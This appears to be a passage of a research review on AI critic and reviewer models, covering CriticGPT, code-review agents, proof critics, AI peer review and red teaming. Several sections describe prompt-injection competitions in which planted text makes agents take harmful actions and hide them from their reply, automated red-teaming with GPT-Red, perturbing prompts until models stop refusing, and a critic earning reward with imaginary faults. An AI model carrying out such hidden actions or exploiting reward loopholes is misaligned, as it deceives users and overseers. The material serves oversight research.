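*CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise false claims of this kind. It used 1,199 comments on code changes, 764 correct and 435 wrong. Human reviewers had made 65 of the wrong comments. The researchers produced the other 370 by altering correct ones, for example by reversing "These imports are not used" or attaching a comment to the wrong piece of code, and experts confirmed that each was now false. The models could search the project's code before deciding. GLM-5.3, the strongest general model in the test,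 accepted 99% of the correct comments but also 79% of the wrong ones. A smaller model that the researchers trained for the task still accepted 62% of the wrong ones. The study did not test human reviewers, and most of the wrong comments were artificial, but the results show that a model can accept a false claim even when the evidence against it is available.

A claim can also depend on knowledge the reviewer lacks. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) prints several comments by OpenAI's CriticGPT on a short encryption program. One is that the program imports its library under a name that could clash with an outdated library, and another is that it skips a check for tampering. According to the paper, at least one of the comments describes an invented bug, but someone who had never used the library couldn't tell which from the code alone. Saunders and colleagues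 write that for some questions there may be no easier check. For example, evaluating a plan to solve climate change may raise complex economic questions, and answering those may require predictions about the climate.

### Learning from human examples

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained their critics mainly on summaries that cover one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, a model wrote that a story took place in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. A reader can confirm this from the last line, where the narrator thanks "Minecraft Steve".

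The researchers collected examples in rounds. First, paid workers wrote questions about passages and answered them, and a model learned to imitate the answers. The workers then read the model's summaries and wrote critiques of them. Each critique had to make one specific point and include a severity rating from minor to critical, with each level meant to be about twice as bad as the one below. The workers also revised the summaries to fix the faults. Finally, a newly trained model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each summary, and the workers marked which were valid and helpful. One model learned all these tasks together.

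| Task | Input | Output | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | Question | Summary | 6,235 |
| Detecting a fault | Question, summary | Yes or no | 31,279 |
| Critique | Question, summary | Stated fault | 15,277 |
| Judging a critique | Question, summary, critique | Yes or no | 41,724 |
| Revision | Question, summary and, half the time, a critique | New summary | 14,323 |

The critique examples all came from summaries with a fault, so the model wrote a critique whenever the researchers asked for one, even if the summary was perfect. The yes-or-no tasks helped with this. For each, the researchers computed

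Pr(yes) / (Pr(yes) + Pr(no))

from the probabilities the model gave to the two words. If it gave 0.6 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the score was 0.75. The score for detecting a fault can determine whether to request a critique at all, and the score for judging a critique can determine whether to show it to anyone.

The experiment also compared revising from a critique with revising directly. Larger models improved their summaries by writing several critiques, picking the one with the best score and revising the summary to address it. But writing eight revisions without a critique and picking the best seemed to work at least as well. Someone who only wants a better summary may therefore not need a critique, which is mainly useful to a person deciding whether to trust the summary.

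A model trained to imitate people is unlikely to write a critique that none of them would have written, so this method may help little on tasks where people overlook the faults.

### Training CriticGPT on planted bugs

OpenAI tried to get past this limit by training CriticGPT with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In this method, people compare a model's outputs, a second model called a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4, and it mostly criticised Python code that ChatGPT had written.

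Contractors first added a subtle bug to an answer from ChatGPT. For example, a contractor might change a function that averages daily sales to divide by the number of days in the month instead of the number of days with data. The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code and aimed for bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. They replaced the critic twice during the project, and many of the later bugs were ones that an early CriticGPT tended to miss.

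The same contractor next compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one compiled from the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained trivial complaints or invented bugs. The contractor also ranked the critiques by overall quality. The reward model learned to predict this ranking, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model predicted would rank highly.

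Planting bugs was expensive, but comparing critiques of unaltered code has several weaknesses. Contractors may prefer the better-written critique, struggle to verify an obscure claim, or fail to notice an important bug that every critique missed. Many answers also contain no severe fault, so the critic learns little from them. But a contractor who has just broken the sales function can immediately tell whether a critique mentions the divisor. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives this as the reason for having the same person plant the bug and compare the critiques.

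The data support this reasoning. Contractors agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when the code had a planted bug with a description. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on unaltered code did much worse, although GPT-4 did the evaluating in that comparison. They also estimated, by rough extrapolation, that a model without critic training would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many planted bugs as the trained critic.

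However, planted bugs are not typical of a model's own mistakes. Those in the study were more severe and harder to find than the natural bugs, and CriticGPT learned not to mention many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Some of its skill still carried over, as contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs that a person had already caught.

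McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant the errors, which might make the errors more natural. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) automates the planting to test models that review papers. Its system maps each paper's main elements and their connections in a *knowledge graph*, then uses the graph to control the type of error and grade its severity. This makes it easy to produce many errors of known types, although they are still planted rather than naturally occurring.

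### Searching for a longer critique

After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT made fewer false claims but missed more bugs. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search procedure that runs each time the critic reviews an answer. A critique quotes passages from the answer and comments on each one, and the search pushes the critic to keep adding passages.

1. The system opens a quotation, which forces the critic to quote part of the answer and comment on it. The critic produces four different continuations.
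2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the system keeps the best two.
3. The system opens a new quotation at the end of both, and the critic again produces four continuations of each, making eight critiques. The system keeps the best two of these.
4. This continues until there have been four rounds.

The first round produces 4 critiques and the other three produce 8 each, for a total of 4 + 3 × 8 = 28. The system then chooses the critique with the highest value of

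reward score + weight × number of quoted passages.

This example uses invented numbers to show what the weight does. Suppose an answer contains three real bugs and the search has produced these candidates, among others.

| Critique | Passages | Bugs caught | Bugs missed | Bugs invented | Reward score | Total, weight 0.1 | Total, weight 0.2 | Total, weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
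| Short | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | **1.3** | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Medium | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | **1.5** | 1.8 |
| Long | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | **1.9** |

At a weight of 0.1, the short critique scores highest, and the reviewer sees one real bug and no invented ones. Above 0.15, the medium critique scores highest, adding one real bug and one invented one. Above about 0.27, the long critique scores highest, adding the last real bug and two more invented ones.

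The weight rewards a quoted passage whether or not the comment on it is true, so only the reward model limits invented bugs. When the researchers ran the same search with ordinary ChatGPT in place of the trained critic, the critiques covered more faults but never reached high precision. CriticGPT's standard setting produced about four quoted passages on average, and other settings between two and five. A developer can change the weight without retraining the critic, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting was best. The best setting depends partly on how much time a reviewer loses to an invented bug.

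Later code reviewers face the same trade-off. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that review agents designed to identify every hidden issue can bury the real issues among spurious ones. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues adjust the balance with written instructions that range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many findings as possible.

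### Reviewers that explore the project and run code

CriticGPT read one question and one fairly short answer. It couldn't open other files or run the code, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines. An early version also gave no significant help to contractors judging solutions to difficult programming contest problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, without running either. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve each problem and the critic got only one attempt to find the flaw.

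Newer reviewers can reason at length before they answer, and they have access to the *repository*, which contains all of a project's files. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes a reviewer that compares the stated purpose of a change with what the change does, follows its effects through other parts of the project, and runs code and tests. Such a reviewer could find out how many rows a macro deletes by running it on a copy of the sheet. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and specialised training improved it further.

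They also found that a model that checks code during another model's training should differ from one that reviews code for people. In training, false alarms are acceptable, and the checking model can use extra information about what the task requires. A model that reviews real projects often has to infer what the developer intended, and people stop using it if too many of its comments are wrong.

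In another experiment, the researchers varied how much computing the reviewer could use. Even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the severe issues that people had already confirmed. More computing mostly reduced false alarms. With less computing, performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code, which suggests that low-compute review is less dependable on the kind of code whose volume is growing fastest. Because the test contained only known issues, it couldn't measure whether a longer search would find new ones.

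Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a system in which several agents each look for a different class of problem. A verification step then tests the candidates against how the code actually behaves, and the system removes duplicates and ranks the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. Teams can add their own rules, such as requiring every claim about the code's behaviour to cite a file and line instead of relying on a function's name. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* describes a deeper version that independently reproduces every fault before reporting it. Citing lines and reproducing faults both make flags easier to check, because the reviewer receives evidence with the claim.

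In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,800 past code changes containing bugs that people later confirmed. They gave agents the project as it stood at the time, without telling them there was a bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of the open-source cases. A similar agent using Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older, did so in 47.7%.

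The agents could run code but rarely did. The one with Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its steps, and the one with GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and sometimes trusted a misleading comment or description. Instructions that encouraged more exploration improved detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by only 10%. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much.

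Yang and colleagues found that even agents with access to the whole repository did worse on large changes and on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code. Performance dropped by as much as 25.5% on one company's private projects, partly because far more of the bugs there couldn't be seen from the change alone.

Other tests give quite different figures. On *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), even the strongest systems detected only about a third of known defects. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight leading models on 265 security flaws in software such as Firefox, and recall ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%. Recall also depended on the software around the model. OpenAI's security-review system lowered it by 8.3 percentage points, mostly by not reporting anything, while Anthropic's raised it by 7.7 points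 at a higher cost. These tests use different bugs and different models, so recall on one doesn't reliably predict how a reviewer will do on another project.

### Critics for proofs and research papers

Mathematical proofs are a natural subject for critics because a proof can reach a true conclusion through a false step. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic to list a proof's faults and then give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, a critique in the right format earned the reward

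1 − |critic's score − expert's score|.

If an expert had given a flawed proof 0, the critic could earn the full reward by also giving it 0, even if every fault it listed was imaginary. The researchers closed this loophole with a second model that checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the reward by that model's rating, so a correct score with imaginary faults could now earn 1 × 0 = 0. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The second model supplied those ratings, so they may overstate the improvement.

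Shao and colleagues report that checking listed faults is easier for a model to learn than finding them, and they used this to replace much of the human labelling. The critic reads each proof many times, and the second model checks every critique that reports a fault. If enough of the most severe critiques pass this check, the proof receives the low score they gave it. If the second model confirms none of the reported faults, the proof receives a 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

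*RefCritic* (2025) trains a critic of mathematical solutions on whether its critiques help a model improve those solutions. This favours specific criticism, since a vague complaint gives the model little to correct.

Some newer critics rely on instructions and tools instead of special training. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system for attempting open problems, the critic is told to act as a strict referee and check the proof paragraph by paragraph, searching the web to confirm cited results and running calculations where they help. If a critic that has followed earlier drafts accepts a proof, a new critic checks it again without seeing those drafts or the reasoning that produced the proof. *MathCoPilot* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, each tested on two theorems, rejected every polished but deliberately flawed proof. This is weak evidence, because a critic that rejected all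 proofs, including correct ones, would also have passed this test.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to find possible mistakes in research papers, then used it again to remove false alarms. The researchers limited the search to mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text, and excluded matters of opinion such as a paper's importance. Human experts confirmed 263 of 316 flags. To estimate recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the system found 60% of those mistakes.

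In one confirmed mistake, a paper said a dataset contained 30 million pairs of items, when it contained about 0.3 million. The system couldn't search the web, so it must have learned the correct size in training. A reviewer could confirm this flag by looking up the dataset, but nothing in the quoted passage would have prompted them to.

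## Whether models find failures that human reviewers miss

The wrong dataset size was easy to confirm once a model had flagged it, but a reviewer who had worked with that dataset might have noticed it without help. The second premise of the argument therefore requires a *missed failure*, a confirmed failure that the same reviewers would not have reported in the same time without a model. Reviewers can't read a flag and then review the output as if they hadn't, so researchers have to compare people who get a model's help with people who don't.

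### Counting what a model adds

In the running example, reviewers confirmed 40 failures among the flags. Suppose that if they had spent the same hours working only from user complaints, they would have found 25 failures, including 15 of those 40. The flags then led them to 40 − 15 = 25 failures they would otherwise have missed. But because they spent the time reading flags, they missed 25 − 15 = 10 failures they would have found from complaints, so the net gain is 40 − 25 = 15.

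Most experiments report only totals, so they measure only the net gain, which can hide how many failures only the model found. If people and a model each find 30 failures and only five are the same, the totals show no gain, although the model found 25 failures that the people missed.

Researchers have used five designs to estimate what people would have missed.

| Design | What happens | Main weakness |
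|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | People look for flaws that researchers put there, with or without a model | Planted flaws may differ from natural ones |
| Second review | A model or another person rechecks outputs that someone has approved | The second reviewer may just be stricter |
| Expert opinion | Experts judge whether a human reviewer would have found a fault | Nobody carries out the review they imagine |
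| Competing searches | People and a model separately try to make the same primary model fail | One side may get more attempts |
| Time per failure | Researchers time people's searches with and without a tool | The tool may only bring the same failures to light sooner |

### Flaws that researchers planted

In their main experiment, Saunders and colleagues compared the faults people found in summaries with and without a model's critiques. For each question about a passage, they gathered three summaries: one by their model, an honest one by a paid worker, and one by the same worker with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Six workers who had not seen the passage then each looked for faults in one summary, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. Nobody had a time limit.

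Workers with help from a model found about 50% more faults than those without it. On the model's own summaries, workers found a fault in 54% of cases without help and 78% with it. Most of the additional faults were minor, but workers with help also found more major and critical ones.

These totals could have risen only because people accepted bad critiques. The misleading summaries provide a check, because the person who planted a flaw could tell whether another worker had found it. Workers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it, so they still missed more than half. The 18-point difference is about two and a half times its standard error, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The people who planted the flaws also judged the other critiques, and they accepted similar shares from both groups, 73% without help and 71% with it. There is weaker evidence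 that help led workers to additional, unplanned flaws. Critiques that were both valid and novel rose from 0.18 to 0.24 per summary, an increase smaller than its standard error.

Help from the model also displaced some of the workers' own reviewing. For every 100 faults that workers without help found, workers with help found about 150, adopting about 100 from the model and finding only about 50 themselves. Roughly half of the model's contribution therefore added to the total, and the other half probably replaced faults that people would have found anyway.

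The model learned to write critiques from the same pool of workers, so its critiques are unlikely to have relied on much knowledge that the workers lacked. Saunders and colleagues describe the critiques as making their workers more careful. The workers could probably have found many of the extra faults themselves, and a second worker reading the same summary might have caught some of them.

Lack of knowledge played a larger part in the CriticGPT study. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to review code with planted bugs, which took them a median of about 50 minutes per answer. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and could run the code and consult manuals. Other contractors then judged whether each critique mentioned the planted bug, without knowing who or what had written it. CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs than the human reviewers did, and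 so did ChatGPT without any special training as a critic.

McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why people missed bugs, and they give three reasons in order of importance: people made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked specialised knowledge, such as how a particular library works, and some bugs were hard to spot. The first reason concerns effort more than ability. The chance of catching a bug rises with the number of claims in a critique, so contractors might have closed part of the gap if they had been required to write longer reviews. Lack of knowledge is a better reason to expect missed failures, because a reviewer who doesn't know that a library behaves unexpectedly has no reason to check.

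The choice of bugs did not favour the model, since contractors had aimed for ones that an existing critic sometimes missed. The results on natural bugs are less informative. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, but *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out that the study reports a preference or a comparison of single critiques, neither of which gives a count of missed failures. The test also left out the bugs that people tend to miss, because a person had already caught every natural bug in it.

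*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long solutions to difficult questions in subjects including medicine, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a strictly logical grammar. Some solutions are correct and others are flawed, with notes by experts on what is wrong. The table shows how often the best model and the human experts identified the specific error in the flawed solutions.

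| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Answers on US law | 82% | 59% |
| Answers on surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Answers on Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether code is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments about code with the right verdict but wrong reasons | 40% | 26% |

The human scores depend heavily on who took the test. A single clinician scored the 34% in medicine, while the 85% in surgery comes from a majority vote of three. The questions differ, so the number of clinicians can't explain the whole gap, but Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that a panel might have done better on the exam questions too. Models made the errors in that set unprompted, which is an advantage over planted bugs.

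On the medical questions, the best model identified 80% of the errors and the clinician 34%, so at least 46% of the errors were ones that the model caught and the clinician didn't. On surgery, the model could have caught anywhere from none to all of the 15% of errors that the clinicians missed, depending on how much its findings overlapped with theirs. Nobody in the study worked with a model's help, so the results don't show how many of the model's findings a clinician would have accepted. The strongest models tested date from spring 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

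### Outputs that someone had already approved

Planted flaws are known in advance but may be unnatural. Any flaws in outputs that have passed review are natural, but nobody has a list of them to check against. For example, the 263 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues' experts confirmed were in published papers, so the original reviewers had let them through. We can't tell from that count alone whether a second human reader would also have caught them.

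McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large number of answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most of the answers had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

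The 24% covers only answers that the critic had faulted, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so the figures don't show that critiques made reviewers four times as likely to notice a problem. Out of 1,000 "flawless" answers, a second reviewer working alone would mark down about 60. If the critic faults 250 of them, reviewers will mark down 24% of those, which is also 60. The critic then finds no more failures than a second human reading would, although it spares people from reading the other 750 answers. If the critic faults 500, reviewers will mark down 120, twice as many as without it. McAleese and colleagues don't give the number that the critic faulted, so the critic may have found many more failures than a second human reading would, or about the same number.

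The critique may also have influenced the reviewer's verdict. A reviewer who reads a confident account of a problem may agree that it is serious when it isn't, or mark down an answer for a fault they would otherwise have forgiven. The experiment does not separate this effect from the critic's choice of answers or from any real help the critique gave reviewers in seeing the fault.

Researchers could distinguish the three explanations by dividing the same answers differently. They could take only the answers that the critic had faulted and show half of them to reviewers without the critique. If those reviewers also marked down 24%, the critic's contribution would be its choice of answers. If they marked down far fewer, the critique itself would be making the difference. To learn whether the critique informed reviewers or misled them, the researchers could attach false critiques to some sound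 answers and count how many of those the reviewers marked down.

Still, the result is useful. The first contractors had approved every one of these answers, and some of the problems were presumably real. A developer that relied on a single human rating would have trained its next model on these answers.

### Asking experts what a reviewer would have missed

Peer review offers another kind of evidence, because experts can compare human and model reviews of the same paper. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collected judgements from 45 scientists on reviews of papers in the *Nature* family of journals. Several were impressed that models had opened the authors' code. One wrote that a human reviewer would not have done so, and that if the code was correct, the paper's core data were wrong. Another agreed that a model had found real data leakage, where information from the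 test data gets into the training data.

These comments suggest that referees miss some failures because they don't read everything. A referee may be able to read a few hundred lines of analysis code but never open the file, because journals seldom expect it and the work is unpaid. A model that reads everything will find faults there even if it reads code less well than the referee. However, one of the scientists reported using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to check whether a model's criticism was valid. Such a check is not fully independent, since the two models may make the same mistake.

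A larger survey found divided opinions. The AAAI conference, one of the main scientific meetings on AI, tried out AI-written reviews for its 2026 edition. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 46.6% of the committee members who responded agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% also agreed that it had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. Authors who submitted papers were less convinced of the benefit, with 34.4% agreeing that the AI review had raised important points that the human reviews left out and 37.6% disagreeing.

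The authors' answers deserve some extra weight because the authors had human reviews to compare, while the committee members had to imagine what a human reviewer would find difficult. But authors may not be the fairest judges of which criticisms of their own work are important.

### Searching for attacks on the same scenarios

The largest reported gap between a model and people comes from red teaming. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red made GPT-5.1 fail in 84% of prompt-injection scenarios tested, compared with 13% for human attackers. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training, and the human attacks came from a public competition that OpenAI recreated on its own systems.

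*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. In each scenario, the attacker could write one piece of text that the model would come across during a task, such as part of an email or a comment in a file. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model carry out a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Participants could choose their own targets, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity.

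GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main rounds. Attacks on several models became more successful somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because people had found a method that worked. GPT-5.1 was the only model that did not receive that many attempts.

The 13% figure is also hard to reconcile with the competition's own results. People succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and no model had a lower share. People must therefore have beaten GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of the scenarios in which they faced it, so OpenAI's 13% must measure something other than whether anyone in the competition succeeded. It may, for example, come from rerunning human attacks on the recreated system. Dziemian and colleagues found that an attack that had worked once did not always work again on the same model.

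A scenario counts as a success if any attack works, so the results depend heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, 14 attempts give a 13% chance of at least one success and 182 attempts give an 84% chance. An attacker could therefore produce the whole gap without being more skilled than its rival, by trying 13 times as often. OpenAI did not report the number of attempts for either side in its announcement.

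Other results suggest that repeated attempts explain part of the gap but not all of it. GPT-Red could test drafts on the primary model and read a record of what the model did, often including the probabilities it gave to each word. In OpenAI's paper on GPT-Red, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attackers when it could write only one attack for each scenario, and it did better when it could test attacks first. GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of tests, which is evidence of skill. But that comparison is between two models, so it doesn't show how well people would have done with as many tests and as much information.

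Even if GPT-Red beat humans in a fair comparison, it would be showing a different skill from CriticGPT's. CriticGPT points out bugs that are already in front of the reviewer, while GPT-Red creates new failures by writing inputs, such as emails, that the primary model obeys. These failures are often obvious once they occur, and a person with more time might produce them too. They still count as missed failures if a human team would not have found them in the hours available. But success at this kind of search is poor evidence that a model will notice a subtle error in a finished answer.

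### Minutes per failure

When people could find the same failures given more hours, the natural measure of a model's help is the time it saves. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, measured this saving at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Their system continued short stories, and a filter was supposed to block any continuation in which a character was harmed. Contractors tried to write passages that described an injury but that the filter would rate as safe.

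Some contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter's score. When they clicked on a word, a language model suggested replacements, and the tool sorted these by how much each would lower the score. The contractors still decided what to write and whether the result described an injury.

| Filter | Average time per failure without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
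| Original | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After training on earlier failures | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

In an eight-hour day, a contractor attacking the original filter would find about 24 failures without the tool and 37 with it. Against the improved filter, the contractor would find about 11 without it and 18 with it. Whether the extra failures count as missed depends on the length of the day, since a contractor without the tool would also find 37 on the original filter after a little over 12 hours. The tool increased the number of failures found by a larger proportion once the easy failures had gone, but the estimate of 44 minutes per failure without the tool on the improved filter is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 67 minutes.

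Contractors needed about twice as long to find a failure in the last version of the filter as in the first. Random testing did not detect this difference. Ziegler and colleagues ran every version on 100,033 ordinary story snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury, and each version let through two or three of the injuries. When failures are this rare, it is much harder for a checking model to outperform a person who searches for them deliberately than one who reads at random.

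Saunders and colleagues also recorded how long workers took. In an early trial, workers without help spent an average of 6.27 minutes on a summary and found 0.74 faults, or about 8.5 minutes per fault. With eight critiques from the model, they spent 6.26 minutes and found 1.31 faults, or about 4.8 minutes per fault. Because the total time was almost identical, the extra faults come close to meeting the definition of missed failures, though the trial had no planted flaws to verify that they were real. Even four critiques saved time, with workers finding 1.06 faults in 5.82 minutes.

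The number of failures found per hour doesn't measure how serious they are. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that their contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the improved filter. When the researchers used the same tool themselves, they found more serious failures with direct injuries, partly because they searched differently. The tool made contractors faster, but finding the worst failures still depended on who was using it.

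### Where people still do better

That difference between contractors and researchers is a reason to be careful with all these results. Most of the reviewers were paid workers doing many similar tasks, often outside their own speciality. McAleese and colleagues write that it is surely possible to find people who would outperform the models in their study. A programmer who maintains the library in question, for instance, would have had the knowledge that the contractors lacked. CriticGPT's lead is therefore over the people OpenAI employed to rate ChatGPT's answers. That is the relevant comparison for a company deciding how to check its own training data, but it is much less relevant to a hospital whose senior surgeons already review every case.

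Tests with planted bugs may also overstate how well models find failures. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude detected five planted bugs in every run, but any experienced reviewer would find bugs of that kind. The next set contained code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, which the code itself didn't reveal. One function calculated tax at a flat rate instead of by brackets, and another interpolated linearly between known interest rates when it should have used a logarithmic scale. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was. In all five reviews of the interest-rate function, the model raised a plausible concern about sorting and declared the calculation correct. Someone who prices bonds for a living would have had a good chance of seeing the real fault.

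The same applies to the macro that deleted whole rows. Its code ran as written, but the rows contained data the user needed to keep. A colleague who knew what the spreadsheet was for might have objected at once, but a critic model is given only the request and the answer. More context would help the critic, but someone first has to realise that it matters and write it down.

Models can also miss omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. Individual systems caught between 30 and 71 of the errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The other seven were all places where Litvak had deleted information, so a reader would have had to know what belonged there to notice the error. This does not prove that people would have noticed the gaps, but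 an experienced referee who expects a certain detail in every paper of a given type can check for it deliberately.

New kinds of system pose a related problem because nobody yet knows what failures to look for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes outside human testers as particularly valuable when a model gains a new ability, such as running code, that has no reliable test. Their findings can then form the basis for automated tests. A red-team model such as GPT-Red is used at that later stage because it needs a definition of success before it starts.

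People also comment on a wider range of matters than AI agents do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the agents' comments were about improving the code or detecting defects, while people also asked about testing, checked that they understood a change and passed on knowledge of the project. Developers adopted 16.6% of the agents' suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions by people. Models therefore report far more faults than people find worth acting on, though the suggestions that weren't adopted weren't necessarily wrong, since developers may have judged them correct but unimportant.

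Some experiments found no clear benefit from model critiques. An early version of CriticGPT did not significantly help contractors choose between solutions to hard programming problems. Before settling on their main experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked workers to compare answers, and used the combined verdicts of five unaided people as the standard. Critiques by people made a single worker significantly more accurate, but the gain from the model's critiques was small enough to be chance. In both cases, reviewers had to decide which answer was better. That decision is harder to influence than a list of faults, because a critique can add a real fault to the list without changing the decision, for example if the other answer has a worse one.

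The review budget limits the force of the objections about expertise. The surgeon, the bond trader and the library's maintainer can each outdo a model on the cases they read, but they can read very few. In the running example, an expert who recognised every failure on sight would still find only about one failure in every 1,000 outputs chosen at random. A model helps such an expert most by finding the cases to read, even if it explains poorly what is wrong with them. The person who caught two of Anthropic's planted saboteurs had this kind of help, reading transcripts selected using the automated auditor's scores.

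## How many flags are real, and which are worth reading

A model's flags help an expert find real failures only if they aren't mostly false alarms. A flagged output is only a *candidate failure* until a person has checked it. Many published failure counts are counts of candidates tallied by a judge model, and the totals can shrink dramatically once people review them.

### From 312 candidates to 19 confirmed failures

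Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) measured this shrinkage in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, using a method they call LEST. They began with the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, documents in which developers describe how a model behaves in safety tests. They found 56 safety claims in the two cards and judged that outsiders could test 29 of them by prompting the models. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or tests that outsiders can't repeat.

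The researchers took 97 requests about self-harm, violence and discrimination from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of requests that models should refuse. Both models refused more than 95% of them. A program then altered the requests in seven ways, such as swapping words for near-synonyms, removing an adjective, rephrasing the whole request or naming a different ethnic or religious group. It could apply several alterations in a row, and automatic filters discarded results that were ungrammatical or differed too much from the original. This left 1,836 altered prompts, which the researchers sent to both models.

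Three safety classifiers labelled each response as a refusal or as compliance, and the majority decided. A case became a candidate if the model had refused the original request but appeared to comply with an altered version. There were 312 candidates, 126 from Claude and 186 from GPT-5.5. Three researchers then read each candidate and checked whether the altered prompt was still a request for the same harmful thing, and whether the model had really provided it.

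| Researchers' verdict | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The altered prompt no longer asked for the same harmful thing | 159 | 51% |
| The model had not really complied | 94 | 30% |
| Unclear, or no agreement | 40 | 13% |
| Confirmed failure | 19 | 6.1% |

Suppose the original request is for a fake doctor's note. If the program deletes the word "fake", the prompt is only about how to get a doctor's note, so a helpful answer is not a failure. If the word stays but the model only explains how doctors issue notes and why forging one is a crime, a classifier may still label the response as compliance because it contains no refusal.

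The verdicts are uncertain. The researchers' agreement was moderate, at 0.557 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But even if all 40 unresolved cases were real failures, the total would be only 59 of the 312 candidates (19%).

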